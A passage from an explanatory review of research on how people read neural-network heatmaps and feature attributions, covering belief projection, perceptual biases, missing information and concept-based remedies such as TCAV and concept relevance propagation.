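$$P(\text{tennis ball}\mid\text{map})=\frac{0.3\times1.80}{0.3\times1.80+0.7\times0.24}\approx0.76.$$

The reader now thinks "tennis ball" is the more likely answer. If the network did choose "tennis ball", the map has corrected a wrong guess. But if the network chose "dog" because of the ball, a faithful map has led the reader to abandon a correct guess.

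The same calculation is shorter using odds. The reader's prior odds on "tennis ball" are 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, and the map multiplies them by $e^{\lambda(0.8-0.3)}=e^2\approx7.4$. Only the difference between the two similarities matters. If the red is entirely on the grass, the displayed map overlaps with neither of the reader's maps, so both similarities are zero and the odds don't change. According to the theory, readers learn nothing about the label from a map unlike any they would have drawn. This is worrying because such a map may be a sign that the network relies on something irrelevant.

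### The test on 89 photographs

Yang and colleagues tested the theory on 89 photos, of which the network, a version of ResNet, had labelled 30 correctly and 59 incorrectly. People guessed which of two labels the network had chosen, the true one or a particular wrong one. If the network had mislabelled the photo, the wrong option was the label it had given. A group of 41 people guessed without heatmaps, and their answers served as the prior. Another 46 people saw the heatmaps. To show what maps people would draw themselves, two further groups marked regions of the photos, 65 people for the true labels and 72 for the wrong ones.

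The table shows how often people correctly guessed the network's label, averaged over photos.

| | Without heatmap | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Network was wrong (59 photos) | 33% | 47% |
| Network was right (30 photos) | 86% | 83% |

People without heatmaps expected the network to choose the true label 73% of the time, but it had done so for only 34% of the photos. Heatmaps helped people recognise the network's mistakes, but they still did slightly worse than a coin toss. For 33 of the 89 photos, people who saw the heatmap were less accurate than people who didn't.

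The theory's predictions of how accurate people would be on each photo had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual results. That is high, but the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and some of the agreement must come from the prior. The prior consisted of other people's answers to the same question about the same photos, so it would have predicted the results fairly well even if everyone in the second group had ignored the heatmaps.

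Comparisons with weakened versions of the theory are more informative. The researchers fitted each version to 88 photos, predicted the answers for the remaining one, and repeated this for every photo. A version that used only the prior had a mean squared error 0.014 higher than the full theory, so comparing the maps improved the predictions. Another replaced the exponential with a curve on which closer resemblance doesn't always make a label more likely. Its error was 0.015 higher, about as bad as ignoring the maps. A third compared maps by adding up the differences between them pixel by pixel, and its error was only 0.005 higher, with a confidence interval from 0.001 to 0.010. Yang and colleagues conclude that people compare meaningful features rather than single pixels. But their own formula is also computed over pixels, so this small difference is weak evidence about what people compare.

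The drawings are another weak point. For the wrong labels, the researchers asked people to mark the regions that they believed "the robot attended to", but for the true labels they only asked people to enclose the object. An outline of a dog is not necessarily the reason someone would give for calling it a dog. The researchers also excluded 95 of the 160 people who drew maps for the true labels because their drawings were too far from the average, on the assumption that attentive people mark roughly the same regions. Some of the 95 were probably careless, but others may have had unusual ideas about what matters in a picture, and the theory implies that such people should read heatmaps differently from everyone else.

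A simpler possible explanation for the 73% is that people chose the true label because they think AI is good at recognising objects, without imagining that it works as they do. When nearly everyone agrees on the right answer, people would make the same guess whether they projected their own reasoning onto the AI or trusted its ability.

### Questions with no right answer

To separate the two, researchers need questions on which people disagree and nobody is wrong. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) used economic choices, such as how much risk to take or how generous to be. People first chose for themselves and then predicted what GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, would choose on behalf of a human user. They earned a bonus if their prediction was close to the model's average choice.

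The researchers distinguish two kinds of projection. In *anthropomorphic projection*, people expect the model to choose like a typical human. In *self-projection*, they expect it to choose like them in particular. Both appear in one formula for what a person predicts:

$$\text{prediction}=\rho\,a+(1-\rho)\,\bar a+r\,b.$$

Here $a$ is the person's own choice, $\bar a$ is the average person's choice, and $b$ is how far the model's real choice is from that average. Someone who doesn't self-project has $\rho=0$, and someone who fully anticipates how the model differs from people has $r=1$. Suppose the average person would give away $4 out of $10, the model would give $6, and a stingy participant would give $1. With $\rho=0.5$ and $r=0.25$, this participant predicts $0.5+2+0.5=3$ dollars, half of what the model would actually give.

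He and colleagues found both kinds. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Each person's predictions also correlated strongly with their own choices. General confidence in AI can't explain this, because if people merely thought the model made good decisions, stingy and generous people would have no reason to predict different choices. People with more experience of AI projected about as much as others, and their predictions were no more accurate.

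This is good evidence for the first half of Yang and colleagues' theory, the prior. It doesn't test the second half, because nobody in the experiment saw a heatmap or other explanation. GPT-4o is also an old model now. He and colleagues accept that newer models may behave more as the average person expects, but they think self-projection will last because people with different preferences will still make different predictions about the same model.

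### Random colours on words

Readers of a heatmap over text only have to compare shades of red to see which words mattered, since a darker red means a more important word. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested whether people can do even this without being influenced by anything else.

In the first of three studies, 50 people each read 150 short English sentences from online reviews. The researchers told them that a model had judged whether each review was positive or negative, and that redder words had influenced it more. For each sentence, participants rated how important one word had been to the model on a scale from 1 to 7, which produced 7,500 ratings. The colours were actually random, and every participant saw different ones.

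Random colours let the study separate the effect of a word's colour from the effect of its meaning. In a real heatmap for this task, a word like "horrible" would often be dark red, so a high rating for it might come from either. With random colours, "horrible" and "table" are each dark red for some people and nearly white for others. If people still rate "horrible" as more important than "table" in the same shade, the model's scores can't be the reason.

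The researchers separated the possible influences with a statistical model that adds up a curve for each of them:

$$\text{perceived importance}=f_1(\text{colour})+f_2(\text{word length})+f_3(\text{sentence length})+f_4(\text{sentiment})+f_5(\text{order})+\dots$$

The data determine the shape of each curve, so an effect can rise and then fall. Further terms allow for combinations of two influences, for people who give high ratings to everything, and for unusual sentences. The model then divides the resulting scale into the seven possible ratings. The method tests only whether something besides colour affects the ratings, so nobody has to decide what the correct rating would have been.

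Colour had by far the largest effect on ratings, as it should, but other factors also influenced them. Ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters and then fell. They were lower for words in longer sentences, and they rose gradually over the course of the 150 sentences. Words with a strongly positive or negative meaning received higher ratings than neutral ones. Each of these effects spanned roughly a tenth of the range that colour did, or less, so they only slightly distorted how readers interpreted the map.

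The second study repeated the procedure with a model that supposedly checked facts and 25 German speakers, who gave 3,750 ratings. The third used English reviews again, but replaced the random scores with real ones from a sentiment model. These were calculated with integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients while the input changes gradually from a blank to the real text. Sixty new participants gave 9,000 ratings, divided equally among an ordinary heatmap and two alternative displays. The table shows which influences were statistically significant for the ordinary heatmap.

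| Influence | English, random colours | German, random colours | English, real scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sentence length | Yes | Yes | No |
| Order of sentences | Yes | Yes | No |
| Colour compared with the rest of the sentence | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sentiment of the word | Yes | Not tested | No |

Most of these effects are distortions of perception or of how people use a rating scale, and have little to do with what readers believe about models. They would presumably also occur if the colours showed something else, such as rainfall. A long word has a larger coloured box and so shows more red, and the effect of word length disappeared when the researchers showed the scores as bars of equal width. A long sentence is more likely to contain a very dark word, which makes the others look pale. The effect of order may mean that people gave lower ratings at first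 to leave room for stronger colours later.

The effect of sentiment is different. Schuff and colleagues think that people answered the easier question of what would matter to them instead of the harder one of what mattered to the model. That is projection, and some of the participants' comments also suggest it. One person let their own opinion override the map, giving a full stop only 3 out of 7 "even though the AI coded it as red color", because it was unclear why a full stop would be important. But another participant thought that the single word "best" ought to matter and still followed the map, giving it a 2 because the colour was so light.

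The evidence for perceptual distortion is stronger than the evidence for projection, because word length mattered in all three studies and sentiment in only one. The third study may have missed an effect of sentiment, because it had only 3,000 ratings for the ordinary heatmap and because a real sentiment model probably gives emotional words darker colours, which makes the effects of sentiment and colour harder to separate. The German study offers some indirect support for projection, since people gave higher ratings to numbers and to expressions of time such as "today", which the researchers think are particularly relevant to whether a statement is true.

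The person who gave the full stop a 3 may not have made a mistake. Random colours make no sense as an account of how a model judges reviews, so a reader who notices this has some reason to distrust them. Schuff and colleagues reply that a model's real reasoning may not make sense either, so a reader who corrects a heatmap to fit common sense will miss the cases where the model behaves strangely.

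### What people do when they have no expectations

If projection were the main source of misreadings, people should rarely misread explanations when they have no idea how the model ought to decide. *CoAX* comes close to testing this, though its purpose was to model how people reason with feature attributions. Its three tasks used tables of five attributes to classify wines, forests and people's incomes. The researchers chose subjects that participants would know little about, and replaced meaningful labels such as "low quality" with "Type 1" and "Type 2".

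Some participants saw a bar next to each attribute showing how strongly it supported the model's decision, but not what that decision was. Others saw signed bars, red for attributes that pushed towards Type 1 and blue for those that pushed towards Type 2. The rest saw only the attributes. Twenty students first thought aloud while predicting the model's output. Another 335 people then did the task online, and the researchers inferred each person's strategy by finding the one that best fitted their answers.

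Everyone in the interviews who saw signed bars ended up weighing the red against the blue. With unsigned bars, people used several strategies. The last column of the table gives the estimated share of test sessions in which people used each strategy, as a range over the three tasks. Random guessing was the best fit for some of the remaining sessions.

| Strategy with unsigned bars | What the reader does | Share |
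|---|---|---|
| Attribution sum | Works out from past cases which way each attribute pushes, then adds up the bars | 37–39% |
| Salient features | Looks at the attributes with the longest bars and recalls cases with similar values | 18–37% |
| Sensitive features | Ignores the bars and relies on the same few attributes every time | 22–35% |
| Importance categorisation | Looks for patterns in the bars and ignores the attributes' values | 3–7% |

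Importance categorisation fails for a reason that also matters for heatmaps. One participant reasoned that a wine was Type 1 if vinegar taint had a longer bar than alcohol, and Type 2 otherwise. But if a high alcohol content pushes the model strongly towards Type 2 and a low one pushes it just as strongly towards Type 1, alcohol's bar is equally long in both cases, and the reader can't work out from it which type the model chose. Few people made this mistake. Ignoring the bars was much more common, and on average it was the least accurate strategy with unsigned bars. One student stopped using the bars because predictions based on them kept turning out wrong.

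People who saw signed bars predicted the model's output correctly in 84 to 95% of cases, depending on the task, compared with 62 to 80% for people who saw unsigned bars and 58 to 68% for those who saw none. The high scores for signed bars are weak evidence of understanding, because adding up the red and the blue practically gives the answer. When the same people made predictions without the bars, their accuracy fell to between 57 and 80%.

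The researchers also wrote a program that imitates each strategy. For most strategies, the program stores earlier cases and gives more weight to those that are recent and similar to the current one. If it retrieves two Type 2 wines with weights of 0.5 and 0.3 and one Type 1 wine with a weight of 0.2, it answers "Type 2" with a probability of 0.8. The weights fall exponentially as cases become less similar, as in Yang and colleagues' theory, but the program compares the new case with past cases, while in that theory the reader compares a map with an imagined one.

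As a group, the simulated readers matched people closely, with a correlation of 0.988 between their accuracy and that of real participants across conditions. They matched individual decisions less closely. With unsigned bars, the program gave people's actual answers a typical probability of about 0.68, compared with 0.55 for the best of three standard machine-learning methods and 0.5 for guessing. But the program has more adjustable settings than some of the methods it was compared with. On a measure that penalises extra settings, where lower is better, it did only slightly better with unsigned bars (25.8 against 27.0) and clearly worse with signed bars (25.7 against 21.3), although the paper marks it as the best there too.

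Even so, the interviews are a problem for the strong form of the projection view. These readers had few beliefs about wine chemistry to project, and they still misread or ignored the bars. They looked for patterns in a handful of examples, and some found the wrong one. People may project when they know the subject, but when they don't, they have to learn from the cases they have seen, and they can't learn much from a bar that doesn't show a direction.

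### Approving the map one would have drawn

In Yang and colleagues' theory, readers compare maps to work out which label the model chose. People who already know the model's answer may use the same comparison to judge whether the explanation is good. Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, call this *explanation confirmation bias*. Readers think better of an explanation when the map highlights the words they would have highlighted. While preparing their study, the researchers noticed that they too were pleased when a map marked the words they would have chosen and disappointed when it didn't.

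Their study used BERT, a 2018 language model, to answer questions about short texts. Forty people first answered such questions and explained their answers, some by highlighting words. Then 136 other people judged whether answers were correct, using different kinds of explanation. Half of the answers were wrong. The researchers told these judges that all the answers and explanations came from an AI, including those produced by people.

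Readers found the human highlights more helpful than the machine-made heatmaps. The difference was 1.2 points on a five-point scale when the heatmaps came from integrated gradients. Readers also rated the quality of the human highlights higher, but only when the answer was correct. Pafla and colleagues suggest that readers agree on which words support a correct answer, and that human highlights usually mark those words while machine-made maps often don't.

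The study doesn't test this directly, because the researchers didn't ask readers which words they would have highlighted. Readers may simply have preferred highlights that led them quickly to the right sentence, which would fit the workload view. Some readers saw only the answer highlighted, and they rated this about as highly as the human highlights. Integrated gradients scattered colour across the whole passage, even after the researchers limited it to 15 words, and readers took longer with it than with either of the other two.

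If the bias exists, it could lead people to accept wrong answers. Pafla and colleagues found that people who trusted the AI more judged its answers less accurately, with a correlation of −0.38. But half the answers were wrong, so distrust was bound to help, and the type of explanation made no significant difference to accuracy. The study therefore shows that people like some maps better than others, but not whether they accept wrong answers because a map resembles their own reasoning.

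### Whether projection is an error or a sensible default

Someone who knows nothing about a classifier has to start somewhere, and their own answer is a good guess if the classifier is usually right. Yang and colleagues' photos made this strategy look bad because the network had mislabelled two thirds of them. People without heatmaps guessed its label correctly about 51% of the time overall. If the network had been right on nine photos out of ten, and people had been as accurate on each kind of photo as before, the figure would have been

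$$0.9\times0.86+0.1\times0.33\approx0.81.$$

With heatmaps it would have been $0.9\times0.83+0.1\times0.47\approx0.79$, so the maps would have made people slightly worse at predicting the output. Heatmaps help overall only if the network is right less than about 82% of the time, because people gain 14 points when it is wrong and lose 3 when it is right. This estimate is rough, since the 3-point loss is based on only 30 photos. But it suggests that people can predict an accurate classifier's output about as well by projection alone as by projection plus a heatmap.

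When He and colleagues repeated their experiment with other humans in place of GPT-4o, participants self-projected to a similar degree. Their predictions were much more accurate, though, because other people are more like them than the model is. In a theoretical analysis, He and colleagues show that self-projecting onto a model can lead people to hand over decisions they should have made themselves. People with unusual preferences may even be better off, because they are less likely to assume that the model shares them.

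A stronger defence of readers' beliefs is that explanations would be of little use without them. In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) prove, under their assumptions, that an explanation derived only from the model can help a reader predict the model's answer but can't, by itself, help them judge whether that answer is wrong. Their example is an alien who knows no human language and sees that a model has highlighted "basketball" in an article that it filed under sport. The alien can learn that the model connects this string of letters with sport, but can't tell whether the connection is a good one, because that takes some knowledge of basketball.

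A reader can use such knowledge to check relevance or mechanism. Someone checking relevance may become suspicious on seeing that a model used race to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Someone checking mechanism may question a model that takes more education as a sign that a defendant will reoffend. A reader without beliefs about crime would not question either prediction.

Chen and colleagues tested this on 242 people, who guessed from age and education whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They saw a model's prediction and which of the two attributes had mattered more to it. For one group, the researchers renamed the attributes "feature A" and "feature B", which gave people little basis for intuitions of their own. This group agreed with the model more often than people who knew what the attributes were. Those who knew agreed more often when the explanation fitted their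 intuitions, for instance when it named education as the reason a young person with a master's degree would earn a lot. The researchers had designed an artificial model for the experiment, so the results show when people agree with a model but not whether they are right to.

These results make it hard to call projection simply an error. A reader who believes that grass has nothing to do with being a dog can compare the model's reasons with their own, see red on the grass and realise that something is wrong. The same reader goes wrong when they see red on the head and conclude that the network must be using the ears, because they assume that its reasons are the same as theirs. Advice to forget what one knows about dogs would prevent this mistake, but it would also make it impossible to notice the problem with the grass.

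### What the theory cannot predict

Yang and colleagues' theory does not account for the reader's suspicion about the grass. Under its formula, a map that resembles neither of the reader's own maps leaves their expectation unchanged. A real reader might well think that a network that uses the grass has probably made a mistake, and switch to the other label. To represent this, the theory would also need to include the reader's belief about how likely the network is to be wrong when it uses odd parts of the picture.

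The theory also makes predictions only about groups. It uses the average of other people's drawings to predict what share of people will choose a label, and it hasn't been tested on whether someone with an unusual idea of what matters reads a map in an unusual way. Even the group predictions require new drawings for each photo and label, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the theory hard to use on a large scale. They think it could also apply to text and tables, but they have tested it only on photographs, and extending it would require a measure of similarity that works for words or numbers.

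The theory also treats each photo separately. A reader who has seen ten maps with red on the background should begin to expect the same of the eleventh, as the participants in *CoAX* learned from earlier cases, but the formulas carry nothing over from one photo to the next. They also leave out the distortions that Schuff and colleagues measured, since the similarity formula uses the map's values as the software produced them, while readers respond to the colours as they perceive them.

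The theory's most important gap is that it doesn't predict the reasons readers attribute to the model. It predicts only which label they will choose, and many misreadings don't affect that choice. One reader may think that the network recognised the dog's ears, and another that it responded to the texture of the fur. Both would draw a patch on the head and correctly answer "dog". To tell them apart, a researcher would have to ask a counterfactual question, such as whether the label would change if the dog's ears were covered.

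## The view that heatmaps leave out what readers need to know

Some researchers blame the explanation rather than the reader. A heatmap shows which parts of the picture the output was sensitive to, but not what the network found there or how it used that information, so even careful readers have to guess.

Suppose three networks all label a photo of a brown, long-haired dog "dog", each for a different reason.

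| What the network responds to in the head | Drop when the head is covered | Dog with its ears under a hat | Dog with a shaved head | White dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointed ears | 0.50 | Misses it | Finds it | Finds it |
| Long fur | 0.50 | Finds it | Misses it | Finds it |
| Brown colour | 0.50 | Finds it | Finds it | Misses it |

The three heatmaps are identical, yet the networks disagree about every new photo. This map is equally likely whether the network used the ears or the fur, so seeing it should not change the reader's odds on "ears". A reader who comes away convinced that the network used the ears must have got that idea elsewhere, for instance from belief projection.

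On this view, people do project their own reasoning onto the model, but they do so because the explanation leaves out information they need. They should therefore make fewer mistakes if someone supplies that information. Making the same map easier to read shouldn't help, because the information still wouldn't be in it.

### The husky and the flute

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) reproduces two heatmaps of one photo of a husky. One shows the evidence for the label "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute", and they look almost the same. The husky map seems sensible on its own, but nobody would accept the same red areas as reasons for calling the animal a flute.

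Rudin grants that a heatmap can help show which parts of a picture the classifier ignores, but objects that it leaves out how the classifier uses the rest. Rudin also criticises researchers for publishing maps only for the correct label. Heatmaps tend to highlight edges, so the maps for different labels often look alike, and this could happen even if the network were always wrong. A reader who sees only the map for the correct label can't notice the similarity.

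One photo can't show how common the problem is, and the resemblance could have several causes. The network may have found its weak evidence for a flute in the same places as its strong evidence for a husky. In that case both maps would be faithful, and the missing-information view would be right about them. If the method instead traces edges regardless of the label, the maps are unfaithful. Scaling could also contribute, by making weak evidence for a flute look as red as strong evidence for a husky. Printing the score next to each map would fix this last problem.

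Less absurd labels raise the same difficulty. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, show a bird that a network labelled "Northern Flicker", a kind of woodpecker. The map is reddest on the head, around a black eye and a red stripe. It does not show whether their colour or shape mattered, or how much they mattered compared with the feathers. Maps for other birds nearly always mark the head or upper body too. In another example, a network put three faces in the age groups 3–7, 25–32 and over 60, and the maps mark the eye region of all three. According to the researchers' more detailed analysis, the network had responded to large irises in the child and to heavy wrinkles in the oldest person.

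In *Semantic match*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2023) discuss a chest X-ray to which a network assigned an 85% probability of pneumonia. A heatmap shows which area contributed most, but not whether the network recognised the same thing there as a doctor does. Cinà and colleagues attribute this criticism to Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), among others. As they summarise it, people have to give the map a meaning themselves, which can leave them with a false sense of understanding, and an explanation that looks plausible may turn out to be spurious.

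### Pictures with captions

To find out how often readers guess wrong about what a network relied on, researchers need networks for which they already know the answer. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, trained four networks on photos of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into the images. In one training set, the caption always named the object. In the others, a random word such as "rabbit" replaced a different share of the correct captions, up to all of them. Each network could therefore learn to use the picture, the caption or both.

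They then tested the networks on photos without captions. A network that depended on captions should do badly on these, while one that used the picture should do about as well as before. By this test, all four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption when they classified cabs. For cucumbers, the result varied by network.

Fifty people recruited online saw heatmaps from one of two networks, one trained on captions that were always correct and the other on captions that were always random. In each task they looked at four photos with their heatmaps. They rated how important the picture and the caption had each been to the network, on two ten-point scales, and their own confidence, on a five-point scale. Each person did six tasks, covering three kinds of object and two heatmap methods.

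People who looked at the maps correctly identified whether the image or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. For cabs, people thought the network trained on correct captions had relied more on the caption than on the image, and they saw no difference between the two for the network trained on random captions.

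The 52% figure depends on a measure of the truth that the researchers call approximate. A network that does well without captions may still use them when they are present, so people who thought the caption mattered to the first network may have been partly right. The second network is a safer test, because its captions were random and so could not help it. People still failed to see that the picture of the cab mattered more to that network than the caption.

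It is less certain that missing information caused these failures. The caption and the object occupy different parts of the photo, so the question was about location, which a heatmap ought to be able to show. Whenever one heatmap method conveyed the right answer, the other did not. The same people had judged maps of the same network, so the difference must have come from the maps. Some maps may have been unfaithful, and others may have been faithful but hard to interpret, because the reader had to compare the total importance of a few bright letters with that of a large, faintly coloured cab.

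### Predicting the next photo

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) tested whether people could apply what they learned from heatmaps to new photos. They asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a network would detect a cat in each of seven photos and a horse in each of another seven. For each photo, participants could study the network's results on 12 similar ones: six correct detections, three misses and three false alarms. Half of the participants also saw heatmaps for these examples, but nobody saw a heatmap for the photo they were asked about.

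Participants with heatmaps predicted 60.7% of the outcomes correctly, compared with 55.1% for those without. Over 14 photos, that is less than one extra correct answer per person, and the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045). Someone who answered "yes" every time would have scored 71%, because the network reported the animal in ten of the photos, including four where it was wrong. Participants could not have known this, but it shows how little they could predict. They were about equally confident with and without heatmaps.

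The maps did affect what people noticed. Participants listed the features they thought the network was sensitive to, and the researchers separated those that a map could mark on or near the animal, such as ears, legs or a saddle, from general ones such as background, colour or blur. The first kind made up 84% of the features listed by people with heatmaps and 55% of those listed by people without. Because these are shares of a total, a rise in one kind means a fall in the other, so the study can't show whether the maps made people overlook the background or only gave them more to write about the legs.

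Alqaraawi and colleagues explain why noticing the legs might not help much. A heatmap of one photo doesn't show whether the score for another photo would fall by 0.1 or 0.6 if the legs were missing. Contrast and lighting may also affect the score, but a heatmap can't single them out because, like a sepia tint, they are spread across the whole picture. When the network misses a cat, the map usually highlights very little, and it can't mark what the network would have needed to find.

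Across all participants, people correctly predicted 79% of the correct detections, but only 47% of the false alarms and 37% of the misses. The paper's conclusion gives 49% for false alarms and 44% for misses. If these are the figures for people who saw heatmaps, which would fit the overall averages, then people without heatmaps predicted only about 30% of the misses, and most of the heatmaps' benefit came from helping people predict misses. But the researchers caution that they did not design the study to compare types of outcome, and four photos of each kind of mistake are too few to show where heatmaps help most. Yang and colleagues' photos showed a similar pattern, with maps helping most when the network was wrong.

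### Answers that the charts did not contain

The low scores in these experiments don't reveal what people were thinking. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people without training in machine learning and asked them to explain their answers. A neural network had given a credit card customer called Alex a score of 31 for a higher credit limit, based on six attributes. Participants saw three explanations of this score, one at a time:

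- a bar chart of feature attributions, showing how much each attribute had raised or lowered the score
- a counterfactual explanation, showing the smallest changes that would have led to a different outcome
- a set of curves, showing how the score would change if one attribute varied and the others stayed the same.

The researchers asked the same four questions about every chart, although no chart contained all the answers. The table shows how many of the nine people relied on an unsupported assumption when the answer was missing from the chart.

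| Question | Bars | Smallest changes | Curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which three attributes affected the score most? | In the chart | 7 | 9 |
| Did this attribute raise or lower the score? | In the chart | 4 | 6 |
| Would the score go up or down if this attribute increased? | 4 | 1 | In the chart |
| What could Alex change to score 50? | 3 | In the chart | In the chart |

People generally read the charts correctly when the charts contained the answer. When they didn't, people often made up a rule for inferring it. One participant saw that three attributes had contributed negatively, concluded that their values were too low, and wanted to raise them. But a value can also count against someone because it is too high, as the number of missed payments would if Alex had missed many.

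Another participant decided that the on-time payment rate had affected the score most because it "has the steepest curve". The curve shows how the score would change if the rate changed, but not how much the present rate contributed, which could be close to nothing if Alex pays on time about as often as other customers. Everyone also assumed that Alex's curves would apply to other applicants.

Xuan and colleagues call such explanations *leaky*, meaning that they hide complicated details, some of which readers need to interpret them correctly. For example, a reader has to know how the software calculated the curves to see that they can't rank the attributes. The study didn't include heatmaps, but they fit the definition. A reader needs to know that a grey square covered the dog's whole head to understand that the red patch doesn't single out the ears.

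The interviews are better evidence of how people reach such conclusions than of how often they do. Xuan and colleagues write that participants rarely concluded that the information was unavailable. But the numbers in the table add up to 34 out of a possible 63, so participants made the recorded assumptions in just over half of the possible cases. The questions may also have encouraged people to invent answers, since someone asked which three attributes "had the biggest impact" will probably assume that the chart contains the answer.

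Later in the interviews, participants saw all three charts together and went through the questions again. The charts now contained every answer, but many of the mistakes remained, which suggests that missing information wasn't the whole problem. People often kept using their favourite chart and took the others as confirmation when they seemed to agree with it. A chatbot that responded to questions with a suitable explanation didn't reliably correct the mistakes either.

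This is a problem for the simplest form of the missing-information view. Participants also needed to know that their first chart couldn't support the conclusion they had drawn from it, which the paper's chatbot, the Explanation Navigator, is meant to point out. But they had already answered the questions and defended their answers before they saw all the charts. The study had no comparison group that saw all the charts from the start, and such a group might have made fewer mistakes.

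### Labelling a map with its question

Heatmaps also usually leave out which question they answer. In late 2025, Elisha and colleagues proposed classifying them by whether that question compares the label with an alternative and whether it concerns a narrow class or a broad group. For a photo of a sports car, the question could be "Why sports car?", "Why sports car and not convertible?", "Why car?" or "Why car and not truck?".

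To make a map that compares two labels, they apply a heatmap method to the difference between the labels' scores. Here is how that might work for a photo of a husky, with invented scores. The scores can be greater than 1 because the network has not yet converted them to probabilities.

| Part covered | "Husky" score | "Shih-tzu" score | Importance for "Why husky?" | Importance for "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" |
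|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 | 6 | | |
| Head | 5 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Body | 7 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

Covering the head lowers both scores by 4, so the lead of "husky" over "shih-tzu" stays at 3 and the head doesn't affect the comparison. Covering the body cuts the lead from 3 to 1. The head is therefore the reddest part of the ordinary map, but only the body is red on the comparison map. Someone who used the ordinary map to explain why the network scored "husky" higher than "shih-tzu" would wrongly point to the head.

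A label stating the question could prevent that mistake, but only if people read it and understand the difference. Elisha and colleagues compared ten heatmap methods using computed scores and did not test the maps on people. The comparison map also doesn't show which feature of the body the network used. Features that count equally towards both breeds cancel out, which narrows the possibilities, but the length, colour or texture of the fur could each explain the remaining red patch.

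### Whether leaving things out is a fault

Every explanation leaves something out. Rudin points out that an explanation completely faithful to a model would be equal to the model, so nobody would need the original. She concludes that people making high-stakes decisions should use inherently interpretable models. Defenders of heatmaps can accept that every explanation is incomplete and reply that an omission matters only if the reader needs the missing information.

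Sometimes the location is most of what the reader needs. In one of Alqaraawi and colleagues' examples, the network correctly detects a train and the map highlights the rails below it. In another, the network detects a train that isn't there, and the map highlights lines that look like rails. From these two maps, a reader can form a reasonable theory about what the network responds to. Similarly, someone who saw how the three dog networks classified a dog in a hat could pick out the one that relied on ears. Several maps and outputs together can therefore reveal things that a single map can't. Still, participants in Alqaraawi and colleagues' study had 12 maps to learn from for each photo and gained less than one correct answer in total.

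Cinà and colleagues reply that critics of feature attribution have generalised from a problem specific to images and similar data. A single pixel means nothing by itself, so readers have to find a meaningful shape in the red area and hope that the network used the same one. An entry in a patient's record, by contrast, already has a meaning. If a model attributes a high risk to systolic blood pressure, a doctor knows what the score refers to and can judge whether the attribution makes sense, for instance because the patient's medication accounts for the reading.

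The interviews about Alex show the limits of this reply. Participants saw named attributes, such as "on-time payment rate", but still drew unsupported conclusions about how the network used them. Naming an attribute shows readers what mattered, which is all Cinà and colleagues claim, but not how the network used it.

One proposal for images is to check the reader's interpretation against other photos. Suppose a reader thinks the red patch on a heatmap of an animal marks its tail. They would check whether similar heatmaps also highlight tails, and whether other photos of animals with tails produce similar heatmaps. If either check fails, the interpretation is wrong. The proposal is still conceptual, since someone would have to decide how similar two heatmaps must be to count as a match. Even if the interpretation passed both checks, the reader wouldn't know whether the tail's shape or its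 colour mattered.

### Adding the missing concepts

A more direct remedy is to show which concepts the network used. Kim and colleagues designed a method called TCAV for this. To find out whether stripes matter to the label "zebra", a user collects pictures of striped things and some random pictures. The software records the network's internal activity for both sets and finds the direction $v$ that separates them. It then checks, for each zebra photo, whether a small step in that direction would raise the "zebra" score $h$:

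$$\text{TCAV score}=\frac{\text{number of zebra photos with }\nabla h\cdot v>0}{\text{number of zebra photos}}.$$

Here $\nabla h$ describes how the score responds to small changes in the internal activity. A score of 0.9 means that making the activity slightly more "striped" would raise the "zebra" score for 90 out of 100 photos. Any set of pictures produces some direction, so the researchers repeat the calculation with different random pictures, typically 500 times, and discard concepts whose scores don't differ reliably from 0.5.

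TCAV shows what mattered for a whole class, but not where in a particular photo, and it covers only the concepts the user thought to test. In the caption experiment, its scores closely matched the approximate truth. But participants judged only heatmaps, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would understand TCAV scores any better.

Achtibat and colleagues combine concepts with locations. They start from an existing heatmap method that passes the output score back through the network layer by layer. If unit $j$ has received a share $R_j$ of the score, it passes on to each unit $i$ below it

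$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j,$$

where $z_{ij}$ is what unit $i$ contributed to unit $j$, and $z_j$ is the total of all such contributions. Their version lets the score through only one *channel* at a time, a group of units that respond to the same pattern anywhere in the picture. This gives a separate map for each channel. The software also displays other pictures in which that channel mattered most, so that the reader can work out what it detects.

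With invented numbers, the result for the woodpecker might look like this:

| Pattern | Head | Torso | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Red spot | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Black eyes | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| **Ordinary heatmap** | **5** | **4** | **9** |

The ordinary heatmap adds up all the patterns, so the head comes out reddest, although the dots on the torso mattered more than any other single pattern. The researchers found something similar in the real photo, where the ordinary map highlighted the head but the dotted texture was the most relevant feature.

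They also tested the method on people. They trained two networks, one of which learned to use a thick black border around the photo. Participants, recruited online in 2022, saw explanations for photos with such a border and judged whether the border had affected the prediction. Each of the five groups of 25 people saw a different kind of explanation. The table shows how often the groups with the new method, the second-best method and the worst method were right.

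| Explanation | When the border mattered | When it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Concept maps with example pictures | 89% | 73% |
| Grad-CAM | 75% | 53% |
| Integrated gradients | 54% | 50% |

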